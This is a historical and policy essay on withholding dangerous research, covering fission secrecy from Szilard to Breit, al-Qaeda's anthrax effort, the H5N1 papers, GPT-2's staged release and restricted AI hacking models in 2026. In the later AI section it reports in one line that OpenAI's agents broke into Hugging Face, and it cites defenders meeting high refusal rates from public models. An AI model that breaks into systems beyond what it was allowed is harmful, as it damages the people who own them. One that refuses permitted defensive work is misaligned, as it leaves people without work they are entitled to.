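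A project began the next month with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist, a Pakistani microbiologist, failed to get the germs he wanted and complained about the shortage of money. Al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000 and turned to Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree. The invasion in October 2001 forced the group to abandon its laboratory in Kandahar, and Malaysian police arrested Sufaat that December. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, writes that the two men did obtain anthrax strains and that only the invasion stopped them. Harmouch runs a security consultancy and is arguing for more vigilance against al-Qaeda today. In both accounts, the group never carried out an anthrax attack.

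The message fits Bostrom's description of an attention hazard almost exactly. Milton Leitenberg, who has written books on biological weapons, drew a much larger conclusion from it. He wrote in the Los Angeles Times in 2006 that exaggerated talk of bioterrorism was "almost certainly the single major factor" in provoking terrorists' interest in such weapons.

Al-Qaeda's history makes this hard to accept. According to Pita and Gunaratna, the group's formal structure already included a committee for weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s. In 1998 bin Laden declared that acquiring such weapons was a religious duty. Harmouch adds that in the 1990s the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan, several hundred times the budget of the 1999 project. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest in them to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve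 gas on the Tokyo subway. Aum had itself tried to use anthrax in 1993, so it is also a counterexample to Leitenberg's generalization, at least if he meant the publicity of the late 1990s.

The rest of the evidence better fits a narrower reading of al-Zawahiri's claim, that al-Qaeda already wanted a weapon that could kill very large numbers of people and American warnings helped turn its attention to germs by making them sound cheap and easy to make. He can't have meant that nobody in the group had thought about weapons of mass destruction before the Americans brought them up. He was also trying to interest a colleague in a project, and the enemy's fear was a good selling point.

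The weapons were harder for al-Qaeda to make than the warnings had suggested. If al-Zawahiri believed what he had heard about easily available materials, the exaggeration may help explain why he thought a few thousand dollars was enough to start. Frisch and Peierls had also made the atomic bomb look much easier to build than it was, but their readers included a government that could pay the extra cost. A warning that makes a weapon sound too easy to build can start a project, but the people who start it still need the skill and money to finish.

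In a well-known story, Shiro Ishii, the army doctor who led Japan's germ-weapons program, reasoned much as al-Zawahiri did. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of germ weapons in war, and Ishii supposedly concluded that diplomats would not have bothered to ban something useless. Bostrom makes the related point that an enemy who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable, as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov did when American papers on fission stopped appearing.

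But the story is weak evidence about why Japan built germ weapons. People usually tell it as an anecdote, without a document from the 1920s showing what Ishii thought when he learned of the ban. Even if the remark is genuine, his motives are unclear, because an officer who already wanted a program could have used the ban to persuade his superiors.

### What defenders need to know

People who might have to defend themselves against a danger also need to hear about it. Frisch and Peierls asked the British government to watch for unusual German purchases of uranium and to find out where Klaus Clusius was working, because he had invented the best method of separating isotopes. They also wanted research on how much radiation a person could safely receive, and teams with instruments to mark out contaminated areas. An official who had never heard of the bomb would have had no reason to do any of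 this. Bostrom grants that studying a danger could do more harm than good, but writes that "one likes to believe" it usually reduces the risk, a hope he doesn't try to test by counting cases.

Defenders and builders often need different information. Pita and Gunaratna say that al-Qaeda tried and failed to recruit scientists who had access to collections of microbes, and they recommend better security at the laboratories that hold them. A laboratory director needs to know that someone might want his samples, and he can learn this without a cabinet secretary announcing on television how few spores would kill a city. Warning him in private would protect the samples without telling al-Qaeda anything.

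Keeping a warning private is less of a safeguard when the government that receives it can also build the weapon. Frisch and Peierls sent their estimate only to the British government. Britain needed it to judge the danger from Germany, but also used it to start its own bomb program.

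## The physicists who tried to withhold fission research, 1934–1940

Frisch and Peierls could easily keep their estimate secret, because very few people knew it and Britain was at war. Szilard had begun asking for secrecy years earlier, in peacetime, and needed physicists in several countries to agree.

### The secret patent

British law allowed an inventor to assign a weapons patent to the Crown and ask for it to stay secret. Szilard did this with his 1934 chain-reaction patent, and warned officials of a small but real chance of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. Weart sees the patent as an attempt to restrict how others used his work, by the only means then open to a scientist. Wellerstein, who reads it partly as a bid for research funds, told Grace that Szilard never expected a patent to stop the Germans. A secret application had to pass technical and security examiners,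 who might take an interest in the invention. MIRI leaves the motive open, and says that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

Szilard could have wanted both. His 1935 letters show that he was serious about secrecy by then, whatever he had hoped for the year before. He told one professor that the scientists in the field would need something like a conspiracy. He proposed to Lindemann, then head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves.

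Leading British physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind. He imagined that a neutron would make an atom radioactive, and that the atom would then give off one or two more neutrons. The physicists also suspected him of wanting to make money from the patent, and found scientific secrecy distasteful. On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. When he learned that Hahn and Strassmann had split uranium that month, he cancelled the withdrawal by telegram.

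### Letters to Paris

Szilard heard about fission in January 1939 from his friend Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian physicist at Princeton. He wanted to reach Fermi and Joliot at once because they were the most likely to look for neutrons from fission. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls that Isidor Rabi, a colleague of Fermi's at Columbia, passed on his request for secrecy and came back with Fermi's answer, "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while he took it to mean taking precautions as if the reaction would work.

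On 2 February Szilard sent Joliot a very tentative letter. He said that physicists in New York were discussing whether to keep such results out of the journals but had not decided, and that he would cable if they did. He added that Fermi was doing experiments at Columbia and might be the first to get reliable results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot too. He said that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, and did not mention secrecy. Joliot therefore learned from both letters that he had competition.

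Joliot had started his own fission experiments in late January, so Szilard did not give him the idea. Lew Kowarski, who worked with Joliot and Hans Halban, recalled that when no cable came they assumed the Americans had dropped the plan, and "we simply published". In their first note, published in *Nature* in mid-March, they reported that fission releases neutrons.

At Columbia, Szilard and Walter Zinn had seen the neutrons on 3 March, and Fermi's group found them in a separate experiment. The physicists finished writing up their results on 15 March, the day German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia, and sent them to the *Physical Review* the next day. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority and arranged for the journal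 to delay printing them.

Then they learned of the French note. Fermi said there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought Columbia could put pressure on Joliot by staying silent, since it could read his results without revealing its own. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department, who took several weeks to decide.

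### The telegram of 31 March and the French refusal

Szilard's friends acted without waiting for Pegram. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist who knew Halban well, cabled him to ask whether Joliot would also delay publication. Weisskopf suggested that laboratories send their papers to the journals as usual, but that the journals hold them until it was certain they could do no harm. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange results in manuscript.

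The plan gained considerable support in a few days. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised their support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, or that anyone could hide important results from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, joined the plan, as did Richard Roberts's group in Washington, which had also detected neutrons. According to Weart, the plan mainly lacked French agreement.

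Joliot's team cabled around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had reported Roberts's work in February. The team had misunderstood that work. Roberts had seen *delayed neutrons*, which the radioactive fragments give off seconds after fission and which are too few to sustain a chain reaction. A press release from Science Service, an American news agency, had wrongly treated the French discovery as confirming his. Szilard cabled back that the Roberts paper was harmless and that the Washington group had promised to cooperate. Joliot replied that he had studied the question and favored publishing now. The correction did not change his mind, so the Roberts story was probably not his main reason. Smyth, however, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* that someone had sent in before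 all the Americans had joined.

Weart collected several other reasons that the French team later remembered. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. The team's main aim was to develop industrial power, and the money they needed for that would be harder to raise if another laboratory published first. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to a pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia department. Weart thinks they might have taken the proposal more seriously if it had come from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American. The team also doubted that manuscripts passing around four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands.

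On 19 April Joliot wrote to Szilard that he had been embarrassed to refuse, because he was certainly among the first to understand Szilard's reasons. He accepted the idea of an agreement in principle, but said it would work only if it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question.

### Why a laboratory would publish

Suppose that laboratories A and B have both measured the neutrons from fission. Each can publish or withhold.

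| | B publishes | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A publishes** | They share the credit, and both have results to show to people with money. German physicists read everything. | A gets the credit and the funding. German physicists read A's results. |
| **A withholds** | B gets the credit and the funding. German physicists read B's results. | Neither gets public credit. German physicists have to make the measurement themselves. |

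If laboratory B publishes, laboratory A loses credit by withholding and protects nothing, so A should publish too. If B withholds, A's choice depends on whether it cares more about credit and funding or about keeping the result from Germany. Two laboratories that both fear a German bomb will withhold if each trusts the other to do the same; otherwise they will publish. A laboratory that thinks a bomb is a distant prospect will publish whatever the other does, because it sees little value in secrecy.

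Joliot's team had little trust in the pact and did not expect a bomb soon. An agreement also became harder to trust as more laboratories joined. If ten laboratories each independently had a 90 percent chance of keeping their word, the chance that all ten would keep it was about 35 percent ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$).

Under Szilard's plan, physicists would send their papers to journals, but the journals would not print them. The date a journal received a paper would prove who had made the discovery first, even if another laboratory published earlier. In the table, A could then withhold its results without losing its claim to priority. Laboratories in the agreement would also exchange manuscripts, so they could keep building on one another's work, while a laboratory that broke the agreement could lose access.

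The plan did less for funding, since a paper held back by a journal would impress few potential funders. It also could not stop laboratories that had never joined from publishing. Szilard later saw that it would also hurt young physicists who needed publications to make their names. He suggested to the chairman of Roosevelt's uranium committee that a special fund might add to their salaries.

Without the French, Pegram decided that secrecy was hopeless. According to Szilard, Pegram also mistakenly believed that the Columbia results had already leaked. Rabi had drawn that conclusion after discovering that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist at the University of Illinois, knew about them, but Szilard himself had told Goldhaber after pledging him to secrecy. The Columbia papers came out on 15 April. In *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons*, Szilard and Zinn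 (1939) wrote that one might expect fission to give off perhaps more than one neutron.

### The paper of 22 April 1939

A week later *Nature* printed the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The Columbia group had estimated about two, and the true value is about 2.5.

The difference mattered greatly in judging whether a chain reaction could work. With two neutrons per fission, half must split another nucleus to keep the reaction going. With 2.5, the share falls to 40 percent, and with 3.5, the middle of the French range, to about 29 percent. A physicist who accepted the French figure could therefore imagine a reactor working even if more than two-thirds of its neutrons were lost to escape and absorption. Weart writes that Columbia's figure made a chain reaction look "only barely possible".

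Weart says the French paper convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility. Besides prompting the warnings to the British and German governments, it led Thomson to begin experiments with uranium. Weart is less sure about its effect in the Soviet Union, where news of the French work may have provoked letters about uranium to the Academy of Sciences at about this time. The writers included Igor Kurchatov, later the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project. According to the *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, Georgy Flerov and a colleague, Rusinov, made their own measurement of the neutrons from fission, so Soviet physicists did not depend on the French result.

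MIRI's claim that Joliot's publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programs goes too far, at least on Weart's evidence. Weart describes officially supported research into nuclear energy, and the British part of it nearly ended that autumn. It is harder to say how much sooner any of this research began because of the paper.

### What the physicists kept back in 1940

In July 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot that nobody had yet raised the really dangerous questions. He said that, if necessary, physicists might still halt certain types of publication and set up "a sort of second line of defense". When war broke out in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American journals kept printing almost everything. In April 1940 an American admiral suggested to Szilard that the scientists censor themselves if they thought it necessary, since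 the government would do nothing.

Szilard had already held back a paper of his own. In February he had sent the *Physical Review* detailed calculations for a reactor of uranium and graphite, concluding that it would very probably work, and asked the editor not to print them until further notice. To put pressure on Washington, he also proposed telling the government that he would publish the paper unless it asked him not to and was willing to act on uranium. Einstein passed the message on. The threat was at odds with Szilard's year of effort to keep such research out of print, and he was probably bluffing, since he had asked the journal for a delay each time he submitted the paper.

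#### The carbon measurement

That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. They found that it barely absorbs them, so graphite could serve as a moderator. When Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, Fermi lost his temper. Pegram then came to share Szilard's view and asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi agreed.

German scientists made their own measurements later that year and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, in which deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen, but never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. It would at least have given the Germans a reason to check their own result. MIRI agrees that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but adds that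 this may not have mattered much, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

Withholding the carbon measurements worked better than withholding the discovery of fission neutrons could have, because three teams had found those neutrons at almost the same time. Carbon's absorption of neutrons was harder to measure, and the people who tried in Germany got it wrong. However, the withheld paper might also have helped the British, who, Weart points out, followed Joliot's refugee collaborators in preferring heavy water and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

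The figure did reach Washington. Smyth reports that Alexander Sachs, the economist who had taken Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, described the Columbia results in a letter to an aide to the president on 15 May 1940. The results strengthened the case for more support. The American government received evidence of feasibility that German physicists did not.

#### Turner's paper and the Berkeley letter

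At the end of May, Louis Turner sent Szilard a paper called "Atomic Energy from U238", in which he predicted plutonium. Szilard recalled that neither he nor Fermi had thought of this. Szilard wrote back at once that his own paper was secret, implying that an official effort to withhold such work was under way. No such effort existed yet, but Turner believed him and asked the *Physical Review* to delay publication.

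Two or three weeks later, on 15 June, the same journal published McMillan and Abelson's letter on neptunium, the first step towards plutonium. Szilard had sought out people working on fission and persuaded them one at a time to withhold their results. McMillan and Abelson did not think they were working on chain reactions, so they had no reason to ask whether their result was dangerous. Their letter brought protests from as far away as Britain.

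Someone who had read the Berkeley letter still needed Turner's idea that the next element in the periodic table might undergo fission. Other physicists were capable of having that idea. In December 1940 Cockcroft recommended investigating plutonium in a letter that went to Washington. He may have worked from the Berkeley letter or from what the Americans were by then telling the British privately, but Smyth does not say which.

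### Breit's committee

Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist who had known Szilard and Wigner for years, found a better method of withholding fission research. As a new member of the National Academy of Sciences, he sat on a committee of its National Research Council, where he proposed a system of censorship. Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940, Weart to around the beginning of June. The Council set up a committee for all fields of military interest, and Breit took charge of its uranium subcommittee, whose members included Pegram, Wigner and the chemist Harold Urey.

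Journal editors sent Breit any paper they had doubts about. He circulated it to the subcommittee's members and told the editor whether to print it. The subcommittee let harmless papers through and passed the others to a limited number of people in the field. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of their authors' public spirit. This was Szilard's plan for protecting priority, now backed by an established scientific body.

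It also needed far fewer people to cooperate. Nearly all important American physics papers went through Tate's office at the *Physical Review*, so an editor could stop a paper even if the physicists who wrote it had never heard of the danger. A system like this might have caught the neptunium letter if it had existed a little earlier. Bernstein relates in *Secrets* that when Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues at Berkeley discovered plutonium in December 1940, they sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, and the details stayed out of print until after the war.

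The war had also changed how scientists felt about secrecy. In June 1940, as France was collapsing, Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure. Joliot's team could no longer undo the arrangement from Paris, because Halban and Kowarski had escaped to England. Breit's success is therefore weak evidence that the same physicists could have kept an agreement in the spring of 1939, when there was no war and a laboratory could publish freely outside the American journals.

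Physicists ran Breit's system without government involvement and expected secrecy to be temporary. Wellerstein traces how civilian officials and then the army took over the system between 1940 and 1943. He thinks the institutions of secrecy that grew from Szilard's campaign were Szilard's most important contribution, ahead of the patent and Einstein's letter.

### Silence as a signal

Successful censorship can itself reveal that research is being kept secret, as in Bostrom's example of Flerov. In the usual story, Flerov noticed in 1942 that fission papers had stopped appearing, inferred that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin.

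The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* describes his letters but does not mention any missing papers. If he did reason from their absence, he was unusually well prepared to do so. In 1940 he, Kurchatov and others had proposed research on chain reactions, and he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. After the German invasion he trained as an engineer for bombers, but got permission to give a seminar in Kazan, where he argued for reviving the Soviet work on uranium. In 1942 he sent Kurchatov pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. Kurchatov did not reply, so Flerov wrote to Stalin, warning that once the West had a bomb there would be no time to decide who was to blame for abandoning the work.

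Flerov could not have learned from the missing papers whether a bomb would work. Nor were they clear evidence of a secret program, because physicists everywhere had left their usual research for war work. Smyth says that this alone soon reduced the flow of papers to Breit's committee almost to nothing. The absence of fission papers would have been stronger evidence if papers on less useful parts of physics had kept appearing. But to someone who already believed a bomb could be built, as Flerov did, it could suggest that foreign governments had started to believe so too.

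Soviet spies supplied much stronger evidence. Breit's committee could keep papers out of the *Physical Review*, but it could not stop spies from copying them. The *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* says that research on fission stopped during the war and resumed after intelligence showed that Germany, Britain and the United States were very active in its military use. By mid-1943 Kurchatov was praising 237 intelligence documents on producing plutonium and enriched uranium. Flerov's letter may have helped, but according to the museum it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Intelligence is the better explanation for the revival of the Soviet program, since it reached the government and described actual work abroad.

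## Later attempts to withhold research: flu viruses and language models

Gregory Breit's committee held back papers that few outsiders knew existed. In the main later attempts, the result was already public, and people withheld only the method or the finished product.

### The bird-flu papers of 2011

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. H5N1 is very dangerous to people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin, had reached a similar result. The US government had funded both teams, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

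The editors saw that the results might help someone make a weapon, so they consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that in December the board unanimously recommended publishing the papers only if the details needed to repeat the experiments were removed. Authorized researchers would still get the full versions. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls the request "unprecedented in the annals of scientific research", although Breit's committee had held back whole papers seventy years earlier.

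The board did want the main finding published. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that until then nobody had been sure H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, so the results were a warning to health officials of a possible pandemic. *US Biosecurity Board Revises Stance on Mutant-Flu Studies* (Butler and Ledford, 2012) reports that members also worried about accidents, because they expected detailed papers to draw other laboratories into the same work, which would raise the chance of a virus escaping.

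*Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* traces the first headlines to Fouchier himself, who called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The board's request probably added to the publicity, and around the end of the year the *New York Times* published an editorial about "an engineered doomsday". But any flu laboratory that followed the news already knew from Fouchier's talk that the experiment could work.

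In February 2012, after a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to consider revised manuscripts. On 30 March the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. The majority thought that nobody could soon misuse the revised papers, that the papers might help officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation on flu. The six dissenters thought someone planning harm could use Fouchier's paper immediately, while health officials were too poorly equipped to benefit from it soon.

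Ken Berns, a member of the board, gave another reason for the reversal in *One Study, Two Paths*. He said the board "couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international system for passing the details to people who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. Breit had done that job with a mailing list of physicists. If Berns is right, the reversal is only weak evidence that the details were harmless, since the board might have kept redaction if someone had been willing to run it.

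*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May. Fouchier's appeared in *Science* in June, according to a newspaper report of the 22nd quoted by the blog emptywheel. The details therefore stayed out of print for roughly five and six months after the board's request. The research itself stopped for longer. In January, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues had agreed to a 60-day pause in experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They extended the pause and ended it only after a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In the laboratories that took part, the pause prevented new results of this kind, which redaction could not do.

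### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but declined to release the full version. It explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that people might use the model to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. That month OpenAI released a smaller version with 124 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. It released versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, then the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. Meanwhile OpenAI and outside partners studied possible harms. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the purpose of the staged release as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

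OpenAI had the largest version of GPT-2 to itself for about six months. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent computer science graduates of Brown University, released their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, trained with donated cloud computing. They said they wanted to show that people outside rich laboratories could build such software. This would have been much less worth showing if OpenAI had released the model, so withholding it seems to have made GPT-2 more attractive to copy.

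OpenAI had found "minimal evidence of misuse so far" by the time it released the two largest versions. It said that this, along with what it had learned from its partners and about beneficial uses, gave it the confidence to publish. Perhaps the fear was exaggerated, or the early months of delay gave people time to prepare. The wait after August can't have made much difference, because anyone who wanted a model of that size could already download one.

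People can now freely download models far stronger than GPT-2. Staged release remained a recommended tactic in 2023, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), but it works only while the parameters stay secret. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through its own servers, and someone leaked the parameters 12 days later. Developers of the most capable models have mostly stopped publishing parameters. They run the models on their own computers and let customers send requests, so they can watch for misuse, cut people off, and give some customers more access than others. For a time in 2022, Anthropic held back its first Claude model altogether.

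### Restricted hacking abilities in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but had no plans for a general release. The company said that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it had already found thousands of serious ones unknown to the software's developers. *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It argued that similar abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and that defenders needed to repair their software first.

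In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access. Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that blocked cybersecurity work that could help attackers as well as defenders. It kept the less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, for vetted users. From August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code and return a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they could not give it other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from direct access,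 which lets a malicious user steer the model.

OpenAI set similar limits on GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A small group of testers would be the first to use it for advanced security work, followed by approved defenders in a program called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) had described the entry conditions in August. Applicants had to prove their identity, make legal declarations about their work and accept monitoring. Everyone else would get a version of Astra trained to refuse requests for advanced security work. In November, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find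 and exploit flaws, to selected customers in a stricter tier.

OpenAI reached a similar level within weeks of Anthropic's April announcement. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalizing a restricted cyber product of its own. OpenAI could not have copied anything in two days, so it must already have been working towards these abilities.

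Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, took longer. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two of the best, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, roughly matched a Claude model from February on short cyber tasks and one from the previous November in longer simulated attacks. A long attack run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with the Claude models.

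If that lag held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have arrived between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned against treating its estimate as a prediction, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were among the largest jumps it had seen. A later British and American test supports this caution. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 in the test but was far behind the leading American models.

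### Hiding that it works and hiding how

People can hide the fact that a technology is possible, or hide only how to build it. In 1940 the British kept the possibility itself secret, telling no outsiders that a small lump of uranium-235 might make a bomb. In the flu dispute, and with GPT-2 and Mythos Preview, the possibility was already public before anything was withheld.

The difference matters to a builder deciding whether to start. The builder in the earlier invented example would not spend 50 million dollars to try for a prize of 1 billion, because he gave the device only a 4 percent chance of being physically possible. Now suppose that a rival demonstrates the device and keeps the design secret. The 4 percent becomes 100, and if he still has a 50 percent chance of making it work, the expected prize rises from 20 million to

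$$1 \times 0.5 \times 1{,}000 \text{ million} = 500 \text{ million dollars}.$$

Keeping the design secret would stop the builder from starting only if it made an attempt cost ten times as much or cut his chance of success to a tenth.

Researchers may also have few new methods to withhold. The biosecurity board noted that both flu teams had used well-known techniques and that other laboratories would probably consider similar experiments. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, which every large AI company was already trying to improve. Restricting access to a finished model hinders criminals who could never train one much more than it hinders a rival company. It stops hindering those criminals once someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model.

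### Time for defenders

Even a few months can help defenders if they repair flaws faster than attackers learn to find them. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June. Anthropic had also searched for flaws with the model, and by April developers had repaired some of those it reported, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Simon Willison, who was not a partner and so could not use the model, called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". Anthropic has an interest in reporting impressive figures, but AISI also treats the time open-weight models take to catch up as time to prepare.

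However, Anthropic itself says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing the flaws that the models find. CyberScoop cites a joint report in which three security organizations said they expected attackers using AI to overwhelm defenders in the near term. CyberScoop also says that an Anthropic product running on a publicly available model had helped repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, so some of the defensive benefit did not depend on restricted access.

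Many defenders also lack access. In June about 200 organizations had access to Mythos Preview, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands would probably need the most advanced tools. Safeguards on the public models can also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many had met high refusal rates. In July OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The responders had been unable to use frontier models, according to Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Some researchers complain that even Daybreak Blue's limits leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak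 Red customers* (2026).

Restricting access to a model makes its developer's claims harder to check. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that independent verification of that model's results was limited. Outsiders can test a restricted model only if they can get access to it, as AISI did with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

The companies gain from deciding who can use their models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a source of competitive advantage among security firms. OpenAI regards sales of defensive security as a critical revenue stream, according to Fortune (2026). Such income gives a company a reason to keep the restrictions longer than safety requires. It doesn't show that the stated fears are false, because a company that sincerely fears misuse would also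 want to vet its customers.

An outside body could reduce that conflict of interest. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed a neutral board to choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access if they reported something unflattering. Anthropic suggested in April 2026 that an independent organization might eventually be the best place for large security projects like Glasswing. In November both companies still ran their own vetting programs.

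## Whether the feared rival was really building

American physicists withheld fission research in 1940 because they feared a German bomb, and the same fear led many of them to work on an American one. Secrecy did them little harm even if Germany had no bomb program, but an American program was expensive and would leave the world with a new weapon either way.

### Deciding without knowing

Rival fear is a good reason for a program when

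$$q \times H > C.$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the rival is building the weapon, $H$ is the harm if only the rival has it, and $C$ is the harm of making the weapon arrive sooner. This version of the inequality for building first is simpler because it assumes that a rival who tries will succeed and that the program would remove the whole danger.

Suppose, for illustration, that $H$ is 1,000 and $C$ is 200. The two sides are then equal when $q$, the chance that the rival is building, is 20 percent. A government that puts that chance at 50 percent expects 500 units of harm if it does nothing. That is more than $C$, so it should build.

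Suppose the government's spies then search the rival's country for the factories a program would need. If there is no program, they will certainly find nothing. If there is one, they have a one in three chance of missing it. They find nothing. That result is three times as likely if the rival isn't building, so the odds that it is building fall from 1:1 to 1:3, a 25 percent chance. The expected harm of doing nothing is now 250, which is still more than the program's 200, so the government should still build. After a second, independent search also finds nothing, the odds are 1:9, or 10 percent. The expected harm of doing nothing falls to 100, and the government should stop.

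A poor search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the rival has no program. If the spies would miss a real program nine times out of ten, finding nothing lowers the chance that one exists only from 50 to about 47 percent. It would take fourteen such searches, all finding nothing, to bring that chance below 20 percent. A government with bad intelligence about a secretive country can therefore find nothing for years and still have a case for building.

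Good intelligence can prevent almost as much harm as avoiding the program. If there is a 25 percent chance that the rival is building, the government's best choice is to build, which does 200 units of harm. If it could find out for certain before starting, it would build only if the rival were real, and the average harm would fall by 150 units to 50. Belfield's main advice in *Are you really in a race?* is therefore to check that the race exists before joining it. But a rival who really is building makes progress while the government checks.

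### Germany's decision of 1942

In 1939 the refugee physicists had good reasons to think it likely that Germany was working on a bomb. Einstein told Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling Czechoslovak uranium, that an institute in Berlin was repeating American experiments, and that the son of a senior German official was attached to that institute.

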